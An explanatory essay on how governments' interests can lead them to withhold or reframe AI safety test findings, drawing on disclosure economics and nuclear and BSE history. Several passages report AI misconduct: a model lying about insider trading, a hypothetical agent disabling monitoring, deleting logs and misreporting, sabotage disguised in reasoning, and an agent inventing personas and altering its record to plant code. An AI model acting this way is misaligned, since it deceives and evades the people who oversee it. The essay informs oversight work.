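# How governments' own interests can lead them to suppress or reframe evidence of AI risk

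## How a finding about AI risk travels from a government test to the public

Since 2023 a handful of governments have run their own tests on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers, the companies that train these models, also test them, but outsiders mostly cannot check their results. Some tests also need sensitive knowledge, about weapons for instance, that only a state holds. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives both reasons for setting up a state body to test models.

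The public often learns what a government test of AI risk found only if the government publishes the result. That same government may be promoting its AI industry, competing with a rival state and running a secrecy system, so its officials can have reasons to withhold or soften bad news. But a testing body also has an incentive to find dangers, because they justify its budget. To tell whether self-interest shaped what the public heard, one has to know who makes each decision and at what stage.

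### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may automatically send a model hundreds of questions, or ask specialists to try to misuse it. They may also run something like a medical trial, in which novices attempt a harmful task with the model's help and the testers measure how much it improved their chances. Increasingly, they test agents, which are models that work through a long task on their own with tools such as a web browser. A good result does not guarantee that a model is safe, and UK AISI, the British testing body, says its tests are not "government safety certificates".

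The findings come in three kinds, and UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) has an early example of each.

- A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would help a person cause serious harm. On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models tested rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.
- A weak safeguard is a protection that fails. Developers build in safeguards against dangerous requests; testers got past them immediately with basic prompting in some cases, and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.
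- Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims, or acting in ways, that its makers and users did not intend. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and had a "colleague" pass it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked about it.

The security case for secrecy depends on the kind of finding. A full account of a dangerous capability may come close to giving instructions for causing harm, and attackers can learn from a full account of a weak safeguard how to get past it. A misalignment finding is usually much less useful to an attacker, so the security case for withholding it is weaker. It is also harder to interpret, because its meaning depends so much on why the model acted as it did, and an official who wants milder wording can often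 find a version that is defensible.

### Who does the testing

The US testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It obtains models through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

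Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It was part of the science and technology department until July 2026, when ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* put AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector in the same department. The institute is not a regulator. Like the US centre, it depends on developers' consent, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its work with the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The institute is much larger than the US centre. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the US centre gets $10 million, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the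 US center for AI safety* (2026).

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate general-purpose models and require access to them. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. No comparable law requires developers to give their models to the American centre or the British institute for testing.

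### One finding, five steps

Suppose testers give a new model a long programming job on a simulated company network. The model switches off a monitoring tool that was slowing it down, deletes the log entries that recorded this, and reports that the job went normally. A finding like this reaches the public through five steps: choosing the question, getting access, interpreting the result, approving it for publication, and releasing it.

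Evaluators will find a deleted log entry only if they run a test that could expose one. The head of the testing body decides what to test for, along with the ministers or agency chiefs who set its priorities and budget. In 2023, British ministers included the ability to deceive human operators in the UK institute's list of concerns, under "loss of control". The US list is narrower. NIST says that the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. These priorities don't forbid testing for hidden actions, and the centre's staff have written about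 AI agents that cheat on evaluations. But if a manager decides that hidden actions by an American model are not a priority, the only public sign might be a gap in a list of topics, which a careful reader might notice.

Testers next need access to the model, and the developer has the most say over this step. It can refuse access, supply the model late, or hide parts of the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text may be the best evidence for a finding about concealment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. They also counted how often each model remarked that it might be in a test. They found no such remarks from GPT-5, but warned that they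 had less of its text to examine. In the hypothetical case, testers who received only the model's final message would have recorded that it did the job normally.

Developers sometimes give government testers extensive access to their models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and noted that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement included no results, so at this stage readers outside government may see only the number of evaluations.

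Then the testers have to decide what they saw. The model may have been hiding what it had done or clearing disk space, or it may have worked out that the network was fake. Souly and colleagues used another AI model to flag possible sabotage, but when people read a sample of the flagged records, every one was a false alarm. In most cases, the model being tested had chosen a poor approach for a reason that sounded reasonable.

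A later round of the same work shows how differently one set of results can be summarised. For UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, testers ran scenarios in which models worked unprompted, and found no sabotage. They also gave each model a task history in which an earlier model had already begun to sabotage the work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of runs. Where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, its visible output disguised what its private reasoning showed in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for two other Anthropic models. If that 65% held for every continued case, disguised sabotage would occur in roughly one in twenty of these staged runs. One could truthfully summarise the results as "no spontaneous sabotage" or as "model hides sabotage in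 most cases where it continues it". The institute reported both findings, said that it did not know what caused the disguising, and added that all the models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

Others sometimes help the testing team interpret its results. In the United States, experts from other agencies may take part in evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, which by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Developers can also dispute the team's interpretation. The public sees the outcome of these discussions only in the choice of verbs and a paragraph of caveats.

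Publication approval, in which an official outside the testing team permits, changes or blocks a report, is the hardest of the five steps to observe. In 2024 the UK institute said that it aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information, but it did not say who applies those restrictions. It now ultimately answers to ministers in the Cabinet Office. The US centre answers to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, and perhaps to others. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. Any of these people might delay the report on the deleted log, ask for a different summary or send it back for more work. Outsiders cannot distinguish a blocked report from a slow one,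 so when the US centre stopped publishing its test reports in 2026, they could not tell from the silence alone which had happened.

Publishing a finding still leaves room to change how it is presented, because someone chooses the date, the title and the press release, and many people read only the press release. When the UK institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, the UK government's press release said that the early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments, and that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the institute's tests. That may be a fair summary, but it adds a second layer of wording between the tester and the reader.

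A finding much like the hypothetical one reached the public in the summer of 2026, which shows that the route can work even for an embarrassing result. During a cybersecurity test in July, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute warned GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing. It also disclosed that its own staff had left internet access open, had misconfigured some of the instructions and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The institute's blog reported further misalignment findings in September and October, on OpenAI's GPT-6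 Astra and again on Mythos 5.

A developer can also tell the public what it knows about its own model, as Anthropic did with four other incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests. But a developer, like a government, has interests that can affect what it publishes.

### Withholding, reframing and what resembles them

Withholding means not publishing a finding, or delaying it past the point where it could affect decisions. If the government publishes the report on the deleted log a year after the model went on sale, when companies have already built the model into their systems, it has still withheld the finding. Reframing means publishing a finding with wording, emphasis or omissions that change what readers conclude from it. For example, the report could reframe the deleted log with a true sentence such as "The model completed its task, with some irregularities in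 logging."

Both terms describe what happened to a finding and leave open why. An official can withhold something for an excellent reason.

Honest disagreement can look like reframing. After the UK institute reported the July incident, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted two specialists who interpreted the same facts differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that testers had asked a system to hack and it had hacked, and that describing this as going rogue risks obscuring the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thought the matter extremely serious because agents from several developers kept choosing routes that nobody had authorised. An official who agreed with Mitchell and wrote a calm summary would not be reframing the finding, as long as the summary included the facts Hobbhahn relies on. To check for reframing,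 one can ask whether the same official would read the same log as calmly if the model were Chinese.

Developers who lend a government an unreleased model may reasonably want its design, internal instructions and launch date kept private, and without that assurance they would submit fewer models for voluntary testing. It is much harder to justify extending this confidentiality to the basic finding that a model on public sale deletes its logs. An agreement might still be drafted to cover that finding, in which case the government withholds it and the dispute is then about whether the agreement was a good one.

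Testers can similarly protect details that would help an attacker by reporting that a safeguard fails and leaving out the prompt that defeats it. The UK institute also keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results. In the hypothetical case, it might well withhold the exact layout of the fake network, and readers would lose very little. When the sensitive details cannot be separated from the conclusion, the official must either disclose both or withhold both, and readers cannot infer a motive from the decision to stay silent.

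### Evidence of a political motive

A political motive here means that an official withheld or reframed a finding because of how it would affect the government's standing, its favoured companies or its relations with other states. The best evidence would be successive drafts of a report that show a change the testers opposed, together with a message giving the political reason for it. Testimony from people who witnessed the decision is almost as good, especially under oath. A pattern of selective publication is weaker evidence but still useful. If a body publishes unflattering results about foreign models but withholds comparable, equally sensitive results about domestic ones, security does not explain the difference. Suspicious timing alone is weak evidence, because reports run late for many reasons.

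The stronger kinds of evidence that a government has suppressed or reframed a finding seldom become public. Drafts stay inside government, and freedom-of-information laws commonly let officials keep internal deliberation private. Without the original result, outsiders cannot show that the published version differs from it. Officials can also have mixed motives. An official who blocks a report that contains both a dangerous detail and an embarrassing conclusion can cite the detail and never mention the conclusion in writing. If nobody commissions a test, there is no draft to leak.

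People with inside knowledge have reasons to keep quiet. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, but they spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for those still working there. The officials described only a reporting line; critics of the arrangement feared that findings could be "altered or muted". The centre also had a more ordinary problem, having gone months without a permanent director.

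## When a government gains from silence, and what its silence reveals

Outsiders who never see a draft report or hear from a witness still know when the government has published nothing. Since around 1980, economists have modeled what a reader can infer from such silence, usually with companies in mind. In these models, a sender who may hold evidence decides what to reveal, and a receiver then makes a decision. Here the sender is a government that tests frontier AI models, and the receiver could be a legislator, a voter or a hospital buying software.

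### Why readers can treat silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the central idea with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie, since anyone can count the apples after the sale. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should expect an empty box. A seller who foresees this states the true number.

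The same reasoning would apply to a government that scores models for safety from 1 to 5, with each score equally common, and wants the public to think well of every model. If it published nothing, readers would assume an average score of 3, so it gains by publishing every 4 and 5. Readers then know that an unpublished score is 3 or lower, with an average of 2, so it gains by publishing the 3s as well. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so it also gains by publishing the 2s, after which an unpublished score can only be a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

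*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full truth would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy doesn't overestimate products on average. Since the buyer's estimates are never too low, and are not too high on average, they must be right every time. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

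If governments and their publics behaved like this, a law against lying would be enough, without a law requiring publication. But government testing often fails to meet the conditions.

Readers have to be able to check what the sender tells them. Grossman contrasts a seller who says a box contains ten oranges with a doctor who claims to be the world's best ulcer doctor. "The model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while "the model completed three of ten hacking tasks" is closer to the seller's, at least once outsiders can try the same tasks on the released model.

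They also have to know how much evidence the sender has. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In another of his cases, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A reader could treat a government's summary of five good results in the same way, but only after learning whether the testers ran five tests or forty. Senders who can't prove they lack further evidence can pretend to have less than they do. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of hiding poor returns by claiming a shorter trading record.

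### When silence may mean ignorance

Company managers often withhold earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting the earnings themselves. One explanation, given by Dye (1985) in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can keep quiet and appear to have none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, found that, under this uncertainty, managers disclose only part of what they know.

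A government that stays silent about a model may have nothing to report. The developer may have refused access, the test may have been inconclusive, or the testers may still be writing up the results.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a serious problem. A government test gives conclusive evidence, one way or the other, with probability q, and officials publish only good news. Silence then covers every model with a problem, plus every sound model whose test was inconclusive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of a problem once a reader has observed silence:

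0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − q))

The table works this out for 100 models, and adds a government that publishes nothing about any of them.

| What officials do | Models they clear in public | Models they say nothing about | Of those, models with a problem | Chance of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish good news only, q = 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Publish good news only, q = 0.9 | 72 | 28 | 20 | 71% |
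| Publish good news only, q = 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Publish nothing at all | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

When q is 1, readers know that the government always has the answer, and Grossman's result holds. When q is lower, a silent government may have a bad model or a sound one whose tests were inconclusive, and readers can't tell which. Better testing makes inconclusive results rarer, so silence from a government with excellent testers is stronger evidence of a bad model than silence from a government with poor ones.

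Proof that a conclusive test took place would also remove the cover for a government's silence, and even a bare record of testing removes some of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside reviewers who work inside AI companies, describes a contract that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers would learn nothing directly about the findings, but they would know that someone had looked. A government could give readers the same information by publishing a dated list of its own tests.

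Few real findings are simply good or bad. For results on a scale, Jung and Kwon's model gives a cut-off: the sender publishes scores above it and withholds the rest. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate the condition. If publishing costs nothing and q is again the chance that the sender has evidence, the cut-off t satisfies

(1 − q) × (m − t) = q × ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx

where m is the average score and F(x) is the share of models that score below x. At the cut-off, the sender does equally well by publishing the score or by letting readers guess. If scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is about 41 when q is 0.5, 24 when q is 0.9 and 9 when q is 0.99. So stronger testing forces mediocre results into the open long before it forces out the worst ones.

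Bertomeu and colleagues also treat ignorance as a special case of a penalty for disclosure that the sender knows and the receiver doesn't. A sender with no evidence faces an infinite penalty. Any other sender publishes when the value of the news, minus the penalty, is at least the value readers would infer from silence. For a government, the penalty might be the help that a report would give to attackers. Because readers can't see the penalty, officials with no security reason for silence can pass for officials who have a strong one.

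When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to company managers' earnings forecasts, they found a substantial share of negative surprises, which the classical models rule out. A self-interested party will therefore publish some bad news when disclosing it has few drawbacks or silence would look worse. A government that has released a few unflattering reports may still be withholding others.

Another innocent explanation for silence is that the evidence is old. In the model of *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), senders with fresh observations pay to certify them, and those with stale ones keep quiet. AI test results go stale quickly, so officials might shelve a report because it describes an AI system that few people still use.

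### Why a blanket ban hides more

In the table, readers' estimate stays at 20% when a government publishes nothing, but rises whenever a government that publishes good news is silent. Readers learn nothing from silence under a complete ban, because officials would have been silent whatever they had found.

The ban leaves readers' average estimate of the chance of a problem at 20%. With selective publication and q at 0.5, their estimates fall to zero for 40 models in every 100 and rise to 33% for the other 60, which also averages 20%. A ban helps the government when people act only once their estimate reaches a threshold. If legislators demand regulation once they put the chance of a problem at 30%, they will demand it for 60 models in every 100 under selective publication and for none under the ban. The government loses the good news about the other 40 models, but this matters little if they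 would have sold anyway.

Readers should stay at 20% only if the decision to impose the ban had nothing to do with what the testers found. Officials who stop publishing right after an alarming result have, in effect, published selectively again. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported order to the US testing centre to stop publishing on leading models' capabilities, and this is one reason the motive for that order matters. A ban also takes discipline, because sooner or later officials will have a good result that they badly want to release. If they release it, readers have grounds to treat the remaining silences as selective.

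A government can have a legitimate reason to commit to silence in advance. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI adviser knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this to deter the attacker. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. Averaged over both cases, the defender does worse than with no adviser. The defender avoids this loss if the adviser commits to revealing nothing before it learns whether the defender is strong or weak. By the same logic, a testing body that confirmed which companies' safeguards had held would point attackers to the companies it left out.

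### Choosing which test to run

Officials can also influence the public by choosing which test to run, even if they report the result in full. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who must report the whole outcome of an investigation but decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The paper's numerical example also applies to a government that wants the public to accept AI models.

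Suppose that 30 of every 100 models are safe, and that the public accepts a model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the public rejects all of them. A perfectly accurate test would lead it to accept only the 30 safe ones. Now suppose that the government instead picks a lenient test, which passes every safe model and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, so the public accepts all 60. This requires no lying, and it works even if the public knows exactly how lenient the test is.

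The government can't get more than 60 acceptances. If the test passed 31 unsafe models, a pass would mean slightly less than a 50% chance of safety, and the public would reject everything again. If it failed a safe model, the government would lose an acceptance and gain nothing. So the best test for the government fails only unsafe models, and passes as many unsafe models as it can while the public still accepts models that pass.

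The lenient test doesn't help the public make more right decisions. If people reject all 100 models without a test, they are right about the 70 unsafe ones. With the lenient test, they correctly accept 30 models and correctly reject 40, so they are still right about 70. With the accurate test, they would have been right about all 100.

Cutting a real test short is one way to make it lenient. If testers have two hours to defeat a model's safeguards, strong safeguards will hold, but so will some weak ones that would have failed within two weeks. An official can then truthfully report that the safeguards withstood attack by experts.

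Kamenica and Gentzkow also let the sender see the result in private and conceal it. The outcome is the same as with full reporting, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. The receiver then treats a missing result as a fail, for Grossman's reasons. Knowing the test design is therefore very valuable, and they point to medicine, where major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

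Outsiders know much less about American testing of AI. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Without them, the public can't easily judge how meaningful a pass is, or notice that a result is missing.

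A government gains from choosing its test carefully only if the public would otherwise reject the models. If people already accept them, an informative test can reduce the government's support but can't increase it, so the government prefers not to test or not to publish. The theory therefore predicts a lenient test when the public is wary, and a ban on testing or publishing when it isn't. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who picks the test and commits to reporting the result gains at least as much as it would by communicating with the same receiver in any other way. By that standard, the choice of test deserves at least as much scrutiny as the decision to publish.

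### What officials gain from silence and from publishing

All of this takes for granted that one knows which way the government wants to push opinion. For companies, Bertomeu and colleagues mention lawsuits, the reactions of competitors and the chance to deter them among the costs and benefits of disclosure. Governments face versions of these, plus several of their own. Officials can gain from keeping a finding quiet because silence

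- protects the sales and share price of a national champion, meaning a company or industry that the government supports as a matter of policy
- spares ministers a public demand to regulate, spend money or explain why they did neither
- hides their own earlier mistakes, such as buying the model for public services or praising its safety
- keeps developers willing to lend models where no law compels them
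- denies attackers and rival states useful details
- reduces the risk of a lawsuit from a company that the report would harm.

Publishing has its own rewards:

- Users who hear a warning in time can protect themselves, and the government has less damage to clean up.
- Ministers can announce a danger together with their answer to it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) did this in October, promising that a "suite of measures" would protect the country.
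- An agency gains influence when people take its subject seriously. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and called for urgent investment in resilience. The warning may well be right, but the agency also has an interest in people hearing it.
- A bad result about a foreign model helps domestic competitors.
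- Evidence of a powerful domestic model may deter a rival state, although it may also make the rival race harder.
- A testing body that has published bad news before will find it easier to reassure people later.
- If readers already fear something worse than the truth, the truth helps.

A government's audiences can disagree about whether a finding is good or bad news. If testers discover that a domestic model can break into well-defended networks, a safety campaigner sees a danger, while an investor sees a lead over foreign competitors. The disclosure models have only one receiver and one scale from bad to good, so they can't predict what a government will do when its audiences disagree. The government may tell the investor about the capability but leave out how easily the testers obtained it.

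Officials who gain from alarm can use the same techniques in reverse. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is closer to this case. If 30 models in 100 are dangerous and the public becomes alarmed once a model is at least 50% likely to be dangerous, an agency that wants alarm would pick a harsh test that flags all 30 dangerous models and 30 of the 70 harmless ones.

An alarmist agency could also publish only bad news, and then its silence would be reassuring. In the example with 20 problem models in 100, its silence would lower the chance that a model has a problem from 20% to 11% if q were 0.5, and to about 2% if q were 0.9. Silence from an agency that publishes only good news would raise the chance to 33% or 71%, respectively. Before readers draw conclusions from a missing report, they need some idea of whether the people responsible for it prefer to publish good news or bad news.

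### Many agencies, leaks and the cost of getting caught

The models treat the sender as one person with one goal, but a government is made up of agencies with different goals. Testers may want to publish because their reputation depends on it, while the industry ministry wants a quiet product launch and the security services want to keep the method secret. These differences can help the public, because if two agencies hold the same verifiable evidence and either may publish it, a finding stays hidden only when both prefer silence. But if both need permission from the same minister, the minister decides, and the public can't infer from silence what the testers wanted.

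Having many agencies also makes silence harder to interpret. Each office that has to approve a report can delay it for routine reasons, such as a lawyer's absence or a dispute over branding. In the worked example, q then becomes the chance that the testers got a conclusive answer and that the report was ready for release by now. A slow bureaucracy has a low q, so its silence is weak evidence of anything. But governments can publish quickly when their leaders want a document out. For example, the British Prime Minister's office published a letter to the Prime Minister from the AI Security Institute (2026) one day after its date.

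Unravelling also depends on readers noticing that a report is missing and asking why. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) lists naive receivers among the known obstacles to it, along with disclosure costs and doubt about whether the sender has evidence. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models investors who react too little when a company gives no earnings guidance. Because they take silence as better news than it is, managers feel less pressure to disclose and so disclose less. Unlike investors, most voters have no money at stake and no analysts to help them, and many have never heard of the body whose report is missing, so a government can probably withhold more than a company can without arousing suspicion.

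Leaks reveal some of what a government withholds, but they also make its silence about the remaining models less suspicious. Take the government that publishes only good news, with q at 0.9. It holds conclusive evidence against 18 of the 20 problem models. If half of those findings leak, the public learns about 9 problem models it would otherwise have missed. The public has then heard nothing about 19 models, 11 of which have a problem, so the chance of a problem given silence falls from 71% to 58%. Readers who count on leaks will worry less when none appears, which slightly lowers the risk to the officials who hid the remaining problems.

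A leak can also show that officials were withholding something. Jung and Kwon describe a manager who has kept quiet until investors learn bad news from another source. The manager may then release the real figures if they are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that the company had them all along. Similarly, a ministry might respond to a newspaper report that a model failed a government test by publishing a milder and more detailed account within days. Its officials would almost certainly have had that account before the newspaper report.

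The prospect of getting caught should deter some withholding. If a minister gains 10 from silence and would lose 50 if exposed, silence benefits the minister only when the chance of exposure is below 20%. But the gain and the loss often fall on different people. The minister gets a quiet launch this year, and if the finding comes out in three years, a successor has to answer for it, along with a testing body whose clean results the public no longer believes. Withholding is also hard to prove, because an honest official with an unclear result would also have called it inconclusive. And an official who worries about leaks can order the two-hour test, so that there is nothing to hide and the full record, if leaked, matches the published report.

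## Governments that promote the industry they test

Governments' wish to protect a national champion comes from industrial policy, the deliberate use of money, contracts, favourable rules or political attention to support chosen companies or sectors. When the officials responsible for industrial policy also oversee safety tests, their hopes for the industry can affect anything from the choice of test to the wording of the press release, often without anyone giving an order.

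### How support for an industry reaches the testers

In the hypothetical case of the model that deletes its log entries, suppose the minister who receives the draft report has promised voters that AI will bring growth, and asks whether the finding is solid. The question is fair, but asking it only about bad results delays their publication, and testers soon learn which reports are approved easily. Growth targets have a similar effect on civil servants, who may get credit for attracting a data centre but none for a warning that makes investors hesitate.

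A government has more reason to suppress or reframe an unfavourable report when it has money at stake. If it owns shares in the developer, the report may reduce their value. If its tax offices already use the model, publishing the report may mean paying for a replacement. Even the hope of investment can matter. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) briefed ministers to use an April meeting with Anthropic's chief executive both to encourage the company to invest in Australia and to recognise the signing of a memorandum with it.

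Staff who move between government and developers have a more personal conflict of interest. A tester who hopes to join a developer may hesitate to criticize it harshly, and one who used to work there may be too ready to accept former colleagues' explanation for a missing log. But a former employee may also know exactly where to look for problems, so a testing body that banned such moves would lose some of its best people.

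Dependence on voluntary access affects even testers who care only about safety. A developer that dislikes one report can withhold its next model, so a conscientious tester might soften one report to keep access to the next ten models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. Legislators also depend on voluntary access. When a House of Commons committee asked about redactions in a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, the company's UK head refused to supply the missing material because it was commercially sensitive. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

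A direct order to drop or change a finding involves at least two people, so it may leave a message or a witness. Self-censorship can be harder to detect, because a tester who expects an objection can soften the wording before anyone else reads the draft. There may also be no harsher draft to find if officials sincerely believe the reassuring version, perhaps because they work mostly with people who share their hopes for the industry.

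### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran a weapons programme, responsible for both promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Walker (2000), the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, gives the fullest short account in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*. Officials feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, while electricity companies hesitated over the cost and the danger. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it could develop.

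The two jobs came into conflict the following year. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which is much more complex than the usual design, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded in an internal report that they had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the review was still open, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisers' doubts at a hearing the next day.

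Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, asked for the report. The AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It then granted a construction permit by three votes to one. The decision was defensible, since the AEC's own staff were more optimistic than the advisers, and the companies had to settle the open questions before they could run the reactor. It is much harder to defend keeping those questions from Michigan, where the reactor would be built.

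The AEC also held back estimates of how bad an accident could be. In 1957 it had released a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Brookhaven's update in the mid-1960s gave worse figures because reactors had become larger. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC tried to put these figures in context by estimating the odds of such an accident. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which for 1,000 reactors could mean up to two a year. Another method gave odds so low that the AEC's staff considered them useless.

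The AEC didn't publish the update, and it later turned down requests for it from anti-nuclear groups and a US senator. Wellock notes that the study's existence was no secret. The AEC had released the 1957 figures while admitting that nobody knew how likely the accident was, so uncertainty about the new numbers would be a weak reason for withholding them.

The clearest case of withholding came in 1970 and 1971, when researchers in Idaho tested whether emergency cooling would work. They heated a nine-inch model of a reactor core, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was a warning rather than proof that the systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint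 Committee, which it was legally required to keep fully informed.

Walker attributes this to the AEC's promotional aims. Electricity companies and Congress wanted faster licensing, the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor, and news of the tests would have helped opponents of new plants. The AEC had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder, despite complaints from its safety advisers. This delayed a larger cooling experiment and any unfavourable results it might have produced.

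The tests became public anyway. Hearings on emergency cooling took up 135 days, and opponents accused the AEC of stifling a staff member who disagreed with it. Critics said a fox was guarding the henhouse. Yet the final push to break up the AEC came partly from the oil crisis of 1973–74, because Nixon wanted a new agency that could license reactors faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and separate agencies for regulation and energy research opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

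### BSE and the British agriculture ministry

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food supported farmers and the food industry, and shared responsibility for food safety with the health department. Its vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. Nobody then knew whether people could catch it by eating beef.

The Phillips Inquiry (2000), a public inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips, found that officials restricted information about BSE in the first half of 1987, largely because they worried about exports and the political consequences. The restrictions slowed reports from vets who might have recognised further cases. Of everything in the BSE case, they most resemble the AEC's silence about its cooling tests.

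In February 1989 a group of scientists chaired by the zoologist Richard Southwood advised that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. In the following years officials and ministers relied on the reassurance as though it were settled science. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

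The government did ban the feed that was spreading the disease among cattle, and it later barred the riskiest cattle organs from human food. These rules were supposed to justify officials' assurances that beef was safe. But the assurances weakened the rules, because the people who had to enforce them in slaughterhouses didn't always understand that lives might depend on it.

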